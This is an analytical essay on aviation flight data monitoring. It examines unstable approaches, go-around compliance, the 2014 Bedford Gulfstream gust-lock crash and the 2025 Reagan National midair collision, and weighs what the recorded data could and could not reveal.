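| Every flight 3 knots faster | 3 knots (19 standard errors) | 8.1% (12 standard errors) |
| 2% of flights at about 20 knots above target | 0.3 knots (1.9 standard errors) | 4.2% (4.2 standard errors) |

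An airline that watched only the average could therefore miss a small group of crews in serious trouble. Averages help most when the analyst has few flights to work with, such as one month's arrivals at one airport. Soliday said in 2004 that major airlines could examine trends from 40,000 flights at a time, and with that many flights even the exceedance count would reveal a rise of half a knot.

The calculation also assumes that the airline knows its earlier average precisely and that flights are independent. Flights share pilots, weather and runways, so chance errors are larger than calculated. A real rise of half a knot might also come from windier weather or a new destination, without any change in how crews fly.

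The British regulator tested some measurements of this kind in a 2012 project on runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the runway. UK CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring Based Precursors Project Part 1* recommends that airlines record, among other things, the height at which each approach first became stable and the length of runway left at touchdown. If crews stabilise their approaches a little later each month, the recorded heights will fall even while every approach still passes the stability check. The trial's approach analysis was faulty at first, and the project team had to change the program and adjust its constants. A careless analyst could have mistaken the effect of such a correction for a change in how crews were flying.

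### Limits that move with practice

An exceedance limit can reveal drift only if it stays fixed. EASA advises airlines to set limits by considering the aircraft's limits, the SOPs and the distribution of values from all their flights. The distribution matters because a limit that half of all flights exceed is useless for finding unusual ones. But if an airline keeps resetting its limits to match what its crews now do, the limits will move with the drift and the exceedance rate will stay flat. NASA's standards loosened in a similar way in Vaughan's account of the shuttle.

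The Flight Safety Foundation created a monitoring programme that pools data from business jet operators, most of which have too few aircraft to detect trends alone. The programme shows how much definitions can matter. *Safety in Numbers* (Darby, 2010) reported an apparently large improvement, with the rate of unstable approach events falling from 12.8% of flights in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009.

The membership changed a great deal in those years. The programme collected data from about 200 flights a quarter until late 2007 and more than 1,200 a quarter in late 2009, when it covered 27 aircraft of 11 types. If the new members already flew more stable approaches than the original ones, the rate would have fallen even if no pilot had improved.

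The programme had also changed its definitions and limits, so in 2011 its analysts reprocessed all the old data with the limits then in use. *Slippery Slope* (Darby, 2011) reports the resulting rates of unstable approaches as 3.2% for 2009, 3.8% for 2010, and an average of 3.8% over the five years. Few of the flights were from 2006, so that year's rate had little effect on the average. But *C-FOQA Data Show Continued Improvement* (Darby, 2013) reports no discernible trend in unstable approaches over the first five years. A fall from 12.8% would have been obvious even with a few hundred flights in the first year, so most of the original improvement probably came from the changed definitions.

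A similar doubt remains about the two audits that ICAO described, but the business-jet programme could resolve its doubt because it had kept the raw data and could apply the new limits to old flights. Raw data has a major advantage here over human observers' notes, which contain only what seemed worth writing down at the time.

The reprocessed data contain some hints of improvement. Operators had unstable approaches on 4.7% of flights in their first year in the programme, then 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.6% and 2.6% in the next four years. That fits with operators learning from their first results, but only the earliest members could have reached a fifth year by 2010, so the later figures describe a smaller and possibly better group. In 2011 the rate of unstable approaches fell to its lowest in six years. The programme also reported that cases of flying too fast with the flaps extended generally drop markedly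 after two years, once operators act on them.

In 2011 the jets crossed the start of the runway at an average height of 36.1 feet, below the target of 50. This was one of the programme's most useful findings, and it required no preset limit. Together with alerts from the ground-warning system, it suggested that pilots tended to dip below the glidepath just before landing. A single year's average cannot show whether pilots had flown higher in earlier years, but it does show that ordinary practice differed from the target.

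### The rise in unstable approaches in 2020

The rate of unstable approaches rose abruptly early in the pandemic, according to recorded data that IATA, the airlines' trade association, pools from airlines in its Flight Data Exchange. FlightGlobal reported that the monthly rate had stayed at about 10 to 15 per 1,000 flights from the start of 2018 to March 2020, then rose to about 28 in April and 37 in May.

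IFALPA's *Unstable Approaches during Reduced Operations* (2020) passed on to pilots an IATA notice that identified high airspeed and low engine thrust as the main factors in unstable approaches. The notice did not explain why these approaches had become more common. Many pilots were out of practice, but the mix of flights had also changed, because airlines cancelled far more of some kinds than others. Controllers with little traffic may also have given crews shorter routes to the runway, leaving them less distance in which to slow down and descend. That would produce this combination of high speed and low thrust, though the data cannot confirm it.

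*Investigating the impacts of COVID-19 on aviation safety* (2022) followed one international airline through 123,140 flights, in three periods of eight months.

| Period | Flights | Exceedances | Exceedances per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to January 2020 | 82,819 | 2,915 | 352 |
| February to September 2020 | 26,128 | 1,328 | 508 |
| October 2020 to May 2021 | 14,193 | 518 | 365 |

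The rise in the second period is far too large to be chance. Exceedances that could lead to a runway excursion increased from 164 to 255 per 10,000 flights. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to pilots losing skill through lack of practice. This is less convincing as a complete explanation because the airline flew even less in the third period, yet its overall rate nearly returned to normal. Short-haul aircraft had the large rise and then recovered, while exceedances on long-haul aircraft rose later, a difference that doesn't show in the average. The study did not adjust for weather, and its three periods cover different seasons.

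The study also counted how many recorded events pilots reported, a figure missing from ICAO's argument about incident reports. Pilots filed 1,384 reports for 4,761 exceedances. They reported 53.4% of the events related to mid-air collision but only 4.3% of those related to runway excursions. The airline required a report only after a go-around, and pilots may not have known that they had exceeded a limit on the approach or landing, whereas an alert from the collision-avoidance system is much harder to miss. If this airline had relied on reports, it would have seen very few of the events related to runway excursions, its most common type of exceedance.

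### What the recorder leaves out

EASA notes that aircraft don't record everything the crew can see, that the recorded value may come from a different source than the one feeding the pilot's instrument, and that the recorder may sample too rarely to capture an event accurately. For example, if the recorder samples a landing gear switch once a second, an aircraft moving at 140 knots travels about 72 metres between samples, and the analyst can't place the touchdown more precisely than that.

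In the business-jet programme, the most frequent event in both 2009 and 2010 was a ground-proximity alert of "unknown warning type". The data showed whether the alert was a caution or a warning, but not what had triggered it. Analysts had to simulate the alerting system to estimate the causes, and most turned out to be deviations from the glidepath.

Software also detects only what it has been programmed to detect. After an Air France Airbus A340 had a serious incident at Bogotá in March 2017, French investigators recommended that European airlines monitor take-off performance, "at the very least, long take-offs". The recorders already held information about speed and acceleration on every take-off, but nobody had programmed the software to examine it.

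Limits can be too loose or too tight. EASA wants limits that catch flying outside normal practice as well as the severe cases that crews must report anyway. CASA is also concerned about limits so tight that they flag trivial or spurious deviations. Pilots may then start flying to stay within the software's limits instead of following the SOP, which CASA says would harm safety. For example, a crew flying too fast might cut the thrust abruptly just before 500 feet. This would improve the recorded speed at 500 feet but make the approach worse. An analyst could catch this by looking at the whole approach, but not by counting exceedances at that height.

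The largest gap in flight data is information about the pilots. The recorder doesn't capture their intentions or conversation, and it often doesn't show which pilot was flying. EOFDM's *Flight data monitoring, analysis techniques and principles* (2021), from a forum of European operators, also lists workload, distractions, weather and radio congestion as missing, and advises airlines not to draw conclusions from flight data alone. FDM can therefore track drift in how crews fly the aircraft, but usually not in how they check one another.

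### Whether exceedances predict accidents

Airlines monitor exceedances because they expect fewer exceedances to mean fewer accidents. The direct evidence for this is thin. Matthews cited data from 1996 showing that the airlines that had used FDM longest had the lowest accident rates. But airlines that adopted FDM decades before they had to probably also had more money, better training and a stronger interest in safety, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of monitoring. Matthews also said monitoring had been proven to prevent accidents, because it had revealed many errors that airlines then corrected. These corrections show that airlines removed hazards, but not that they prevented accidents, since nobody knows which hazards would have caused one.

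In 2020, during the pandemic, the accident rate rose along with unstable approaches. IATA (2021) counted 38 accidents that year, down from 52 in 2019, while the number of flights fell by 53%. IATA's *Safety Report 2020* puts the accident rate at 1.71 per million flights, up from 1.11. With so few accidents, the increase is only just larger than chance would easily explain, and IATA's *Safety Report 2021* later gave a lower rate for 2020, of 1.58. Among IATA's member airlines, the rate fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.83. The totals also include accidents unrelated to the approach. The increase is therefore very weak evidence of a link between unstable approaches and accidents.

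Accidents are too rare for a single airline to learn much from its own record about whether reducing exceedances prevents them. At 10 to 15 unstable approaches per 1,000 flights and 1.11 accidents per million flights, at most about one unstable approach in 9,000 could have led to an accident in 2019, even if every accident had begun with one. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would expect one accident of any kind in about nine years. If it halved its exceedances, it could take decades to learn whether that had affected its accident rate.

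For some exceedances, physics gives better evidence of a link to accidents than statistics does. The energy the brakes must absorb grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft that touches down 10% too fast has about 21% more energy to lose on the same runway. Taxiing in too fast was also among the business-jet programme's most common events, but its link to serious accidents is much less clear. An airline that counts fast touchdowns and fast taxiing in a single exceedance rate could report an improvement only because its pilots have started to taxi more slowly.

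## Unstable approaches that end in a landing

Most airlines require crews to go around if an approach is unstable at or below a set height, but crews hardly ever do. Observers and flight recorders have both measured this, so it is probably the best documented departure from a written rule in airline flying.

### What the rule requires

Under the Flight Safety Foundation's guidelines from 2000, an approach should be stable by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud or poor visibility and by 500 feet in clear weather. This means the aircraft is on the correct path, close to its target speed and descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute, with its wheels and flaps out for landing and its thrust set to hold the speed. Most airlines require a go-around if any one of these conditions is not met.

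An aircraft that arrives too high or too fast needs more runway. An FAA rule of thumb is that every 10 knots of extra speed adds about 500 feet to the landing distance on a wet runway, and every 10 feet of extra height at the runway's start adds about 200. A crew that is 20 knots fast and 20 feet high would need about 1,400 feet more than planned. Requiring the approach to be stable by a fixed height also spares the pilots from judging, at a busy moment when they expect to land, whether they can still correct the problem.

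The Foundation began a project in 2011 to find out why crews ignore the rule. Its final report, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), estimates that a decision to go around could have prevented 54% of all airline accidents. Blajev and Curtis multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of runway excursions that a go-around could have avoided (83%). But they also say that only 33% of accidents are runway excursions, so the excursion study by itself supports a figure of about 27%. Even that is generous, because almost any landing accident looks like one the crew could have avoided by not landing.

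### How often crews go around

In the LOSA archive for 2002 to 2006, Merritt and Klinect found that 5% of flights had an unstable approach and that crews went around on 5% of those. At those rates, 1,000 flights would include 50 unstable approaches, of which two or three would end in a go-around and the rest in a landing. The archive's 4,532 flights would have included only about 11 such go-arounds, so the true go-around rate could be from about 3% to 8% of unstable approaches.

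Much larger sets of recorded data give similar results. The newest American figures come from the *Approach and Landing Go-Around Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2022) by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry body. The team matched flight recordings from 2015 to 2018 with weather data and reports from pilots and controllers. Crews went around on 3% of unstable approaches, and on 16% of those the team classed as egregious.

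| Source | Unstable approaches per 1,000 | Go-arounds from them | Landings from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merritt and Klinect (cockpit observers) | 50 | 2–3 | 47–48 |
| Blajev and Curtis (earlier studies) | 35–40 | 1–2 | 33–39 |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team (recorded data and reports) | 30 | 1 | 29 |

The first column depends heavily on what counts as unstable. The European programme Data4Safety, which EASA coordinates, pools flight data from airlines and needed one definition that would work for all of them. Its *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) describes that definition, which analysts tested on about 1.4 million flights by eight aircraft models. The software checks 12 criteria below 1,000 feet. It counts an approach as unstable if the aircraft breaks three of them above 500 feet or one below 500 feet.

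Suppose a jet in cloud passes 900 feet at 25 knots above its reference speed, with everything else in order, and slows down before 500 feet. Under the Foundation's guidelines the crew should have gone around, but the European software would not count the approach as unstable. The FAA's data-sharing programme, which supplied the American figures, has used a similar definition that requires more than two faults between 1,000 and 500 feet. Its count of unstable approaches therefore probably leaves out many with a single early fault.

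Analysts set the European limit for low thrust at the first percentile of the engine speeds recorded on approaches by each type of aircraft and engine, so this limit would also change with the way pilots fly if analysts recalculated it.

The go-around rate seems to have changed little. Organisations that track it told Blajev and Curtis privately that it had stayed at 3% to 5% for a long time, and the American team found only a marginal recent increase. The figures therefore show a wide and steady gap between rule and practice, but they can't show whether crews drifted away from the rule or never followed it. *Go Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), an article in the aviation magazine AIN, describes a Civil Aviation Authority safety notice that calls landings from unstable approaches a persistent issue and mentions an uptick.

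### Why crews continue

Merritt and Klinect ask whether crews continue unstable approaches because of operational pressure, poor airmanship or "foolish bravado", but don't answer the question. An observer can see a crew land from an unstable approach, but can't record why they continued if the pilots say nothing about it.

The Foundation had the Presage Group, a consultancy, survey 2,340 pilots online, and 73% said they had landed from an unstable approach at least once in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned those who had also gone around in that time to recall either their last go-around or their last unstable landing.

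The pilots who recalled landing had seen much less danger. Asked how far they had considered the instability risky or unmanageable, on a scale from 1 to 6, they averaged 2.36, against 4.20 for those who recalled going around. In the whole sample, 56% of the pilots who described a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those who described a landing. Pressure from the company hardly featured. Pilots who had landed rated its influence on their decision at 1.25 out of 4, and commercial pressures such as schedules and connections at 1.60. They gave the highest rating, 2.68, to their own experience. (Few pilots would admit to bravado in a survey, even an anonymous one.)

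Blajev and Curtis conclude that crews who continue an unstable approach are less aware of their situation. These crews play down the threat, talk about it less, and expect no consequences from their company. Landing from an unstable approach then becomes normal, which Blajev and Curtis compare to Vaughan's account of NASA.

The survey supports this less firmly than its random assignment suggests. Pilots were randomly assigned which type of event to recall, but flying conditions differed between the two types. The approaches that ended in a go-around had more wind shear (20% against 13%), more wet or icy runways (12% against 6%) and less clear weather, though excessive speed was about equally common in both groups. Some of the difference in perceived risk was therefore probably a difference in actual risk. Memory may explain more of it, because a pilot who continued and landed smoothly has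 a reason to remember the approach as manageable. The groups also made up 16% and 36% of the sample, a gap that an even random split would not produce. If more pilots dropped out of one group than the other, the comparison is no longer random.

Pilots who had landed mostly described the landing as normal, but they also tended to agree that they should not have made the decision they did (4.15 out of 6, against 1.43 for those who had gone around). This suggests that they did not simply consider the rule wrong, although a survey about unstable approaches may encourage regret.

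Incident reports are more useful for explaining how approaches become unstable. In *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation*, Kaya, Stallard and colleagues (2025) took 6,461 reports from one airline and analysed the 195 about arrivals on one runway at London Gatwick. They also interviewed seven experts. Most of the variation they found was in controlling speed, setting the flaps and landing gear, managing the flight path and communicating with controllers. In one case, a controller gave the crew an unusually quick route to a point about 11 nautical miles from the runway. The crew used the speed brakes to stay on the right path but still had trouble with their speed, and went around. Reports like these can't be used to calculate a rate, though, because pilots at the airline in the pandemic study reported only 4.3% of events related to runway excursions.

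### Evidence that the practice is dangerous

In a Foundation study of landings over 16 years, 48% of runway excursions followed an unstable approach. If about 4% of all approaches are unstable, an unstable approach is about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion, because (48/4) ÷ (52/96) ≈ 22. In a Boeing study of overruns from 2003 to 2010, 68% followed stable approaches. If the other 32% followed unstable ones, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 11. Both ratios are rough, because investigators may be quicker to call an approach unstable when they know it ended badly, and a strong tailwind can cause both the instability and the overrun. But only a very large bias could explain the whole difference.

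The American figure for egregious cases, where crews still land 84% of the time, is even harder to excuse. Crews go around on these approaches about five times as often as on unstable approaches in general, so they are evidently using some judgement. But if they were ignoring the rule only when it was safe to do so, they would go around on most of them.

Managers also seem not to know how often crews follow the rule. In a Presage Group survey of 128 airline managers, only 45% claimed to know their own crews' compliance rate, and those who gave a figure put it at 34% on average. Blajev and Curtis consider this estimate far too high, although they could not check it against the companies' data. A flight data programme could have supplied the actual rate at 91% of the companies.

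Many of these programmes raise an alert only when an approach breaks more than one criterion, although the company's rule requires a go-around for breaking just one. Blajev and Curtis ask why crews should worry about approaches that management does not want to hear about. This looks more like Vaughan's kind of drift than Snook's, because managers monitor a looser standard than the one in the manual.

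### Evidence that the rule is too strict

Most unstable approaches end without harm. Based on 2019 figures, at most about one in 9,000 could have led to an accident. A go-around has risks of its own, because the crew must apply power, climb, retract the flaps and wheels and follow new instructions within a few seconds. Most pilots get little practice at go-arounds outside the simulator. A short-haul pilot makes one or two a year, and a long-haul pilot makes one every two or three years.

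To assess these risks, reviewers for the Foundation's project examined 64 published accident and incident reports involving go-arounds and rated 18 of the go-arounds as high risk and 25 as moderate. The reviewers did not choose the cases at random, so these proportions don't show how risky ordinary go-arounds are. Analysts also found more than 1,500 go-arounds in data from almost 500,000 flights, or about one in 340 approaches. Crews exceeded the speed limit for their flaps on 2.4% of go-arounds in single-aisle jets and 3.4% in larger ones. Attendees at a conference held for the project heard that one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome.

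If crews obeyed the rule every time and nothing else changed, go-arounds would rise from about 3 per 1,000 approaches to about 40. About four of those 40 would be potentially hazardous, at a rate of one in ten. That figure is probably too high, since pilots are more likely to report a go-around that went badly, and they would get better at go-arounds with more practice. Crews might also take more care to be stable in time if they knew they would otherwise have to go around. Still, with so many more go-arounds, full compliance with the present rule would not obviously be safer. Blajev and Curtis accept that nobody has yet worked out at what point continuing becomes more dangerous than going around.

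Many pilots put that point lower than their companies do. In a second part of the survey, they thought an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and descent rate until about 500 feet. The Foundation's guidelines partly supported this view, since on a circling approach (where the crew manoeuvres visually to line up with the runway) the wings need not be level until 300 feet.

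The European analysts also found the usual limit on descent rate too sensitive. Lower limits, such as 1,000 feet per minute for three seconds, produced many false alarms, so they chose 1,200 feet per minute for five seconds. These false alarms are weaker evidence against the usual limit than they seem, because an alarm is false only if experts already consider the approach acceptable, and their opinion may have shifted along with ordinary practice.

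Disagreement with the rule doesn't explain who breaks it, either. Among pilots who had both gone around and landed from unstable approaches, those who recalled a go-around and those who recalled a landing agreed almost equally with their company's policy (4.29 and 4.24 out of 6).

The criteria probably catch many approaches that carry little risk. That does not excuse landing from severely unstable ones, which any sensible replacement would still forbid. The strict rule may even contribute to those landings, because a pilot who has landed safely from many unstable approaches may come to see "unstable" as a poor sign of danger.

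### Changing the rule and the calls

Blajev and Curtis propose a looser rule with three heights. At 1,000 feet the crew should have the flaps and wheels set for landing, and at 500 feet the approach should be fully stable. A crew that misses either target may continue if it can still meet the next one. If the approach is unstable at or below 300 feet, the crew must go around without hesitation.

The 300-foot figure is based on an extreme case, in which an aircraft with idle engines is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, about twice the normal rate. The engines may need eight seconds to produce enough thrust to climb. If the descent rate stays the same, the aircraft loses 1,500/60 × 8 = 200 feet in that time, which leaves a margin of 100 feet.

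The report also recommends that the pilot who is not making the decision call out the state of the approach at each height on every flight. If pilots speak only when something is wrong, silence can mean that the approach is stable, that nobody has noticed a problem, or that a junior pilot is afraid to mention it. A required call removes that ambiguity. The Civil Aviation Authority notice similarly recommends standard calls with fixed responses, so that the response to "unstable" at 500 feet would be "go-around". Blajev and Curtis think automatic warnings could be the most effective measure. They also want airlines to set compliance targets and follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew.

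There is little evidence yet about which of these measures work. Continental's improvement was a fall in unstable approaches, not a rise in the share that end in a go-around. A couple of airlines told the project privately that their crews go around almost every time, so high compliance is possible. However, the report does not name them or describe their methods. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found large differences between airlines but could not say whether training, culture or something else caused them. Its data end in 2018, too soon after the Foundation's report to test the recommendations. The project's review committee wanted an operational trial before the Foundation adopted the three heights.

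In any such trial, the new rule would improve compliance on paper even if no pilot flew differently, because a crew that is unstable at 500 feet and stable at 350 breaks the present rule but would satisfy the new one. Crews might also start to stabilise later because they are allowed to, and a compliance rate based only on the new rule would not reveal it. The FAA's data-sharing programme has been developing a measure of the height at which an approach meets each criterion. An airline could use this measure to apply both rules to the same flights and see whether its crews were stabilising later. It would still need to ask the crews, or put an observer in the jump seat, to learn why they landed.

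## Two accidents whose warning signs were already recorded

Most airline managers who don't know how often their crews go around could find out from their own flight data. Before two American accidents, people could also have learned about the hazard from existing records. A business jet's recorder held evidence that its pilots almost never completed a basic check, and they crashed in 2014 after skipping it again. Several organisations held records of helicopters passing close to airliners around Reagan National Airport in Washington, but nobody with the power to move the helicopters did so until after a collision killed 67 people in January 2025.

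### A check that one crew almost never completed

On the evening of 31 May 2014, two pilots tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, in a Gulfstream G-IV whose flight controls were locked. The jet ran off the end of the runway and burned, and all seven people on board died, according to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates American aviation accidents.)

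A gust lock holds a parked aircraft's elevator, ailerons and rudder still so that wind can't damage them. The pilots failed to release it while starting the engines, then skipped a check that would have revealed the mistake, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Gulfstream G-IV N121JM, Saturday 31 May 2014*. Plane & Pilot's *The Gulfstream Gust Lock Crash* explains that one checklist required the crew to release the lock and a second required a pilot to move all the controls through their full travel. Investigators found no sign on the voice or data recorder that the pilots had worked through the checklists.

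The jet also carried a quick access recorder, which held data from earlier flights. Investigators found that the pilots had not completed the control check before 98% of the previous 175 take-offs. Apparently nobody had used the recorder to look at this crew's habits before the crash.

The 98% figure is for incomplete checks, so it doesn't show how often the pilots checked nothing at all. The difference matters here because the gust lock holds all three sets of controls, so a pilot who tried to move any one of them should have noticed the lock.

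The missing check was one of several causes. According to Flying's *NTSB Issues Bedford GIV Crash Report*, the NTSB also criticised the pilots for reacting badly once they realised the controls were locked, and Gulfstream and the FAA for missing faults in the lock system during certification.

### The same omission on other business jets

The NTSB asked NBAA to find out how common the omission was. For NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), a project team pooled recorded data from 143,756 flights made between 2013 and 2015 by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types. The team counted a check as complete only if every control surface on the manufacturer's list moved fully in both directions, after allowing for sensor accuracy.

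Crews made only a partial check before 22,458 flights (15.62%) and no valid check before another 2,923 (2.03%). Altogether, 17.66% of take-offs lacked the full check the manufacturer required. NBAA blamed complacency and a lack of discipline, but its team also noticed that manufacturers describe the check in different ways. Unclear instructions may therefore explain some of the partial checks.

The headline rate overstates how many crews could have missed a locked control, because most of the crews it counts did check something. The 2.03% is closer but is probably still too high, because a pilot who moved the controls only halfway would have failed the team's test and still discovered the lock.

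The sample may instead understate how common the omission was across the industry. It came from operators with FDM programmes, which only about 1% of business aircraft operators had. If operators that monitor their flights are also more careful in general, the omission was more common among the rest.

The crash changed crews' behaviour only slightly and briefly. Crews skipped the check entirely on an average of 2.80% of flights before the crash and 1.47% after it, but the rate had risen to 2.03% by December 2015. The overall rate of incomplete checks barely changed, averaging 17.66% up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it.

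That flat total conceals a change that may have been useful. In January 2013 crews made no check on 6.29% of flights and a partial one on 11.36%, which also adds up to about 17.7%. Over the next three years, partial checks seem to have replaced some of the missing ones. Against a gust lock this is a real improvement, and an analyst who followed only the combined rate would have seen nothing. (The mix of aircraft in the data may have changed as well.)

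A simple alarm would have found the Bedford crew's habit before anyone knew it would end in an accident. An analyst could ask about any crew with five incomplete checks in a row. If every flight had the same 17.66% chance of an incomplete check, a given set of five flights would set off the alarm about once in 5,800 times, because 0.1766^5 ≈ 0.00017. Real crews have habits, so the alarm would sound more often, but those habits are what it is meant to find. A crew that left the check incomplete on 98% of flights would have about a 90% chance of setting off the alarm within its first five flights.

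The analyst would still have to rule out a faulty sensor and then talk to the pilots. None of this requires knowledge of the crash. The manufacturer already required the check, and the recorder already stored the movement of the controls.

### Helicopters below the approach to runway 33

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south past Reagan National Airport on Route 4, a charted helicopter route along the east bank of the Potomac. A regional jet from Wichita, which PSA Airlines was flying for American Airlines, was arriving from the south. The two aircraft collided. NTSB chair Homendy describes the accident in her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

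The controller had asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took the jet low over the helicopter route. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. Their instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for keeping clear of the other aircraft. The controller agreed. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing everyone on both.

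The maximum altitude on that part of Route 4 was 200 feet, but even a helicopter that obeyed the limit had little margin. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) puts the gap between a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shoreline and a jet on the normal glidepath to runway 33 at about 75 feet. The gap shrank as the helicopter moved away from the bank. An Army instructor testified that the Army expected its pilots to hold an altitude to within 100 feet, so an error the Army considered acceptable could use up the entire gap.

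The FAA had not designed its helicopter routes to keep helicopters and airliners apart, although many helicopter pilots could reasonably have assumed that the low ceiling was meant to do so. FAA rules required an annual review of each route chart, but when the NTSB asked for records of these reviews for the Washington chart, the FAA could not provide any. Someone may have done the reviews without recording them, but then nobody could check whether the reviewer had compared the route with the approach to runway 33.

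### What the records contained

The largest set of evidence came from radar. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on Route 4 and the adjoining Route 1 came within 1,000 feet of an arriving or departing airplane 4,067 times. In 348 of these encounters, they came within 500 feet.

The NTSB's monthly averages of 65.6 and 5.6 imply about 62 months of data (4,067 ÷ 65.6), but the period it names has 86 months. In its final report, the NTSB does not explain the 24-month difference. A table of runway use from the same radar system leaves out 2020 to 2022, so the encounter count may also skip part of the pandemic, when there was much less traffic. If the data do cover all 86 months, the averages fall to about 47 and 4.0. The hazard looks serious on either calculation, but the averages cannot be reliably compared with another airport's until the FAA or the NTSB confirms how many months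 the data cover.

Encounters may have been increasing. CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* (2025) counted 99 passes within 500 feet in 2024 alone, or about eight a month, though CBS may have counted differently from the NTSB. Price, the head of the NTSB's safety data group, acknowledged in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) that early and later estimates of close encounters had conflicted.

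Helicopters also flew too high. Of 523 flights on the northern part of Route 4 between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 were above the maximum altitude at least once. A single stray radar position is enough to count a flight, but 17% of all recorded positions on that stretch were too high, which is hard to explain as stray errors.

| Record | What it showed near the airport | What people did with it before the collision |
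|---|---|---|
| FAA radar tracks | 348 passes within 500 feet; half the flights on part of Route 4 too high at least once | The FAA did not count either |
| The FAA's automatic risk reports | 874 reports from June 2022 to May 2025 | FAA reviewers classed none as a near midair collision |
| Airliners' flight data | 78 instructions to climb or descend because of a helicopter, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines and the FAA's data-sharing programme reviewed these instructions |
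| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airline, union and FAA reviewers identified no increased risk |
| Army helicopters' flight data | Unknown | The Army used the data only for maintenance |

Some pilots described the problem clearly. In 2013 an airline captain who had come within 200 feet of a military helicopter wrote that what would be alarming elsewhere "has become commonplace at DCA", the airport's code (Good Morning America published the report). In April 2024 another captain on approach reported a helicopter about 300 feet below the aircraft. The controller had given no warning of it.

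These reports were easy to miss among the others. The 85 reports of close calls with helicopters were among 16,116 that pilots voluntarily filed about the airport, or about one in 190. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airport's airspace over 11 years, and only 90 of them, about one in 1,900, described a close call between a helicopter and an airplane. Someone who read the reports in the order they arrived could easily have gone weeks without seeing one.

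The Army had even less information. Pilots in the brigade that flew these routes filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. They may often not have known there was anything to report, because an airliner's collision-avoidance system alerts only the airliner's crew, and the helicopter's crew gets no warning unless their aircraft has its own system. After the crash, one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been setting off these alerts and changed its standard operating procedures.

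### Who could have acted

At Bedford, one person could have found the problem by downloading the recorder and checking how the controls moved before each take-off, and could then have spoken to the two pilots. Around Washington, people looked at some of the records, but most of them saw only part of the problem or had no authority over the route.

PSA's monitoring programme was good by industry standards. It tracked every instruction that its aircraft's collision-avoidance systems gave crews to climb or descend. But PSA had no access to the FAA's radar data, and shared data from other airlines reached it three to six months late. The Army did not ask for the FAA's data. The Department of Defense had required FDM on military aircraft, but an Army official testified that the department had repeatedly declined to pay for it. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade's only full-time safety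 manager was responsible for five battalions and could spend about half his time on flight safety.

The Army's altitude problem was a typical case for FDM. The NTSB blamed the crew's excessive height partly on errors in the helicopter's barometric altimeters, which the Army had not properly explained to its pilots. Pilots can't report that they are too high if their instruments show that they aren't. Homendy argues that analysts reviewing recorded flights would probably have noticed the exceedances and asked why there were so many. That is plausible, but a programme that stored only the barometric altitude would have stored the same errors, so the analysts would have needed to compare it with another source, such as radar.

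The FAA had by far the most data, including the radar tracks, the controllers' reports and some of the airlines' data, and it had software built to find risky encounters. The software sent reviewers 874 reports about the area, a few of them from after the collision. According to Homendy, the reviewers mostly asked whether anyone had broken a rule. Visual separation was legal, so a helicopter could pass very close to a jet without breaking any rule. Nick Fuller, a senior FAA official, told the NTSB's hearing that "most of the operations that we looked into were actually compliant", CBS News reported.

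This failure differs from the one at Bedford, where the crew was breaking a clear rule. A reviewer who compares practice with the rules can find skipped checks but will learn nothing from a count of encounters the rules allow.

Some controllers at the airport did recognize the danger. They formed a working group after a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, close to where the 2025 collision took place, and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway. A former union representative at the tower said FAA management had rejected the idea, according to The Air Current. The tower's operations manager testified that the military relied on the routes for national security. The NTSB found no documents recording either the proposal or a reply.

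In 2022 the group of controllers tried a simpler measure. They used the FAA's automatic risk reports to pick out three places where a collision was most likely, and asked the FAA to mark them as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. One was where Route 4 passes under the approach to runway 33. The FAA office responsible for charts declined because its specifications used "hotspot" only for places on the ground.

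In 2023, the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they gave one controller responsibility for both helicopters and airplanes. On the night of the collision, one controller was doing both jobs. The NTSB thinks that having to write down a reason had made supervisors more likely to consider the risk. Without the log, nobody could easily find out how often supervisors combined the two jobs.

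### Which alarms would have worked

Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told CBS News that the encounters had probably looked like "noise in the data". That defence is fair if the records look alarming only to people who know where the crash happened. After any accident at a busy airport, investigators with half a dozen databases will find something that resembles a warning. A fairer test is to choose an alarm that someone could have justified in 2023 and check whether the data would have triggered it.

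| Possible alarm | The figures for Reagan National | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More collision-avoidance instructions per flight than the US average | 13.9 per 10,000 flights, against 21.7 | No alarm |
| Any helicopter and airliner within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month | About 13 alarms a day |
| Any helicopter and airplane within 500 feet | 4.0 to 5.6 a month | About one alarm a week |
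| Any helicopter and airliner within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 2.2 a month | About one alarm every two weeks |
| More than 10% of helicopter flights above a route's maximum altitude | About 50% on part of Route 4 | Alarm |
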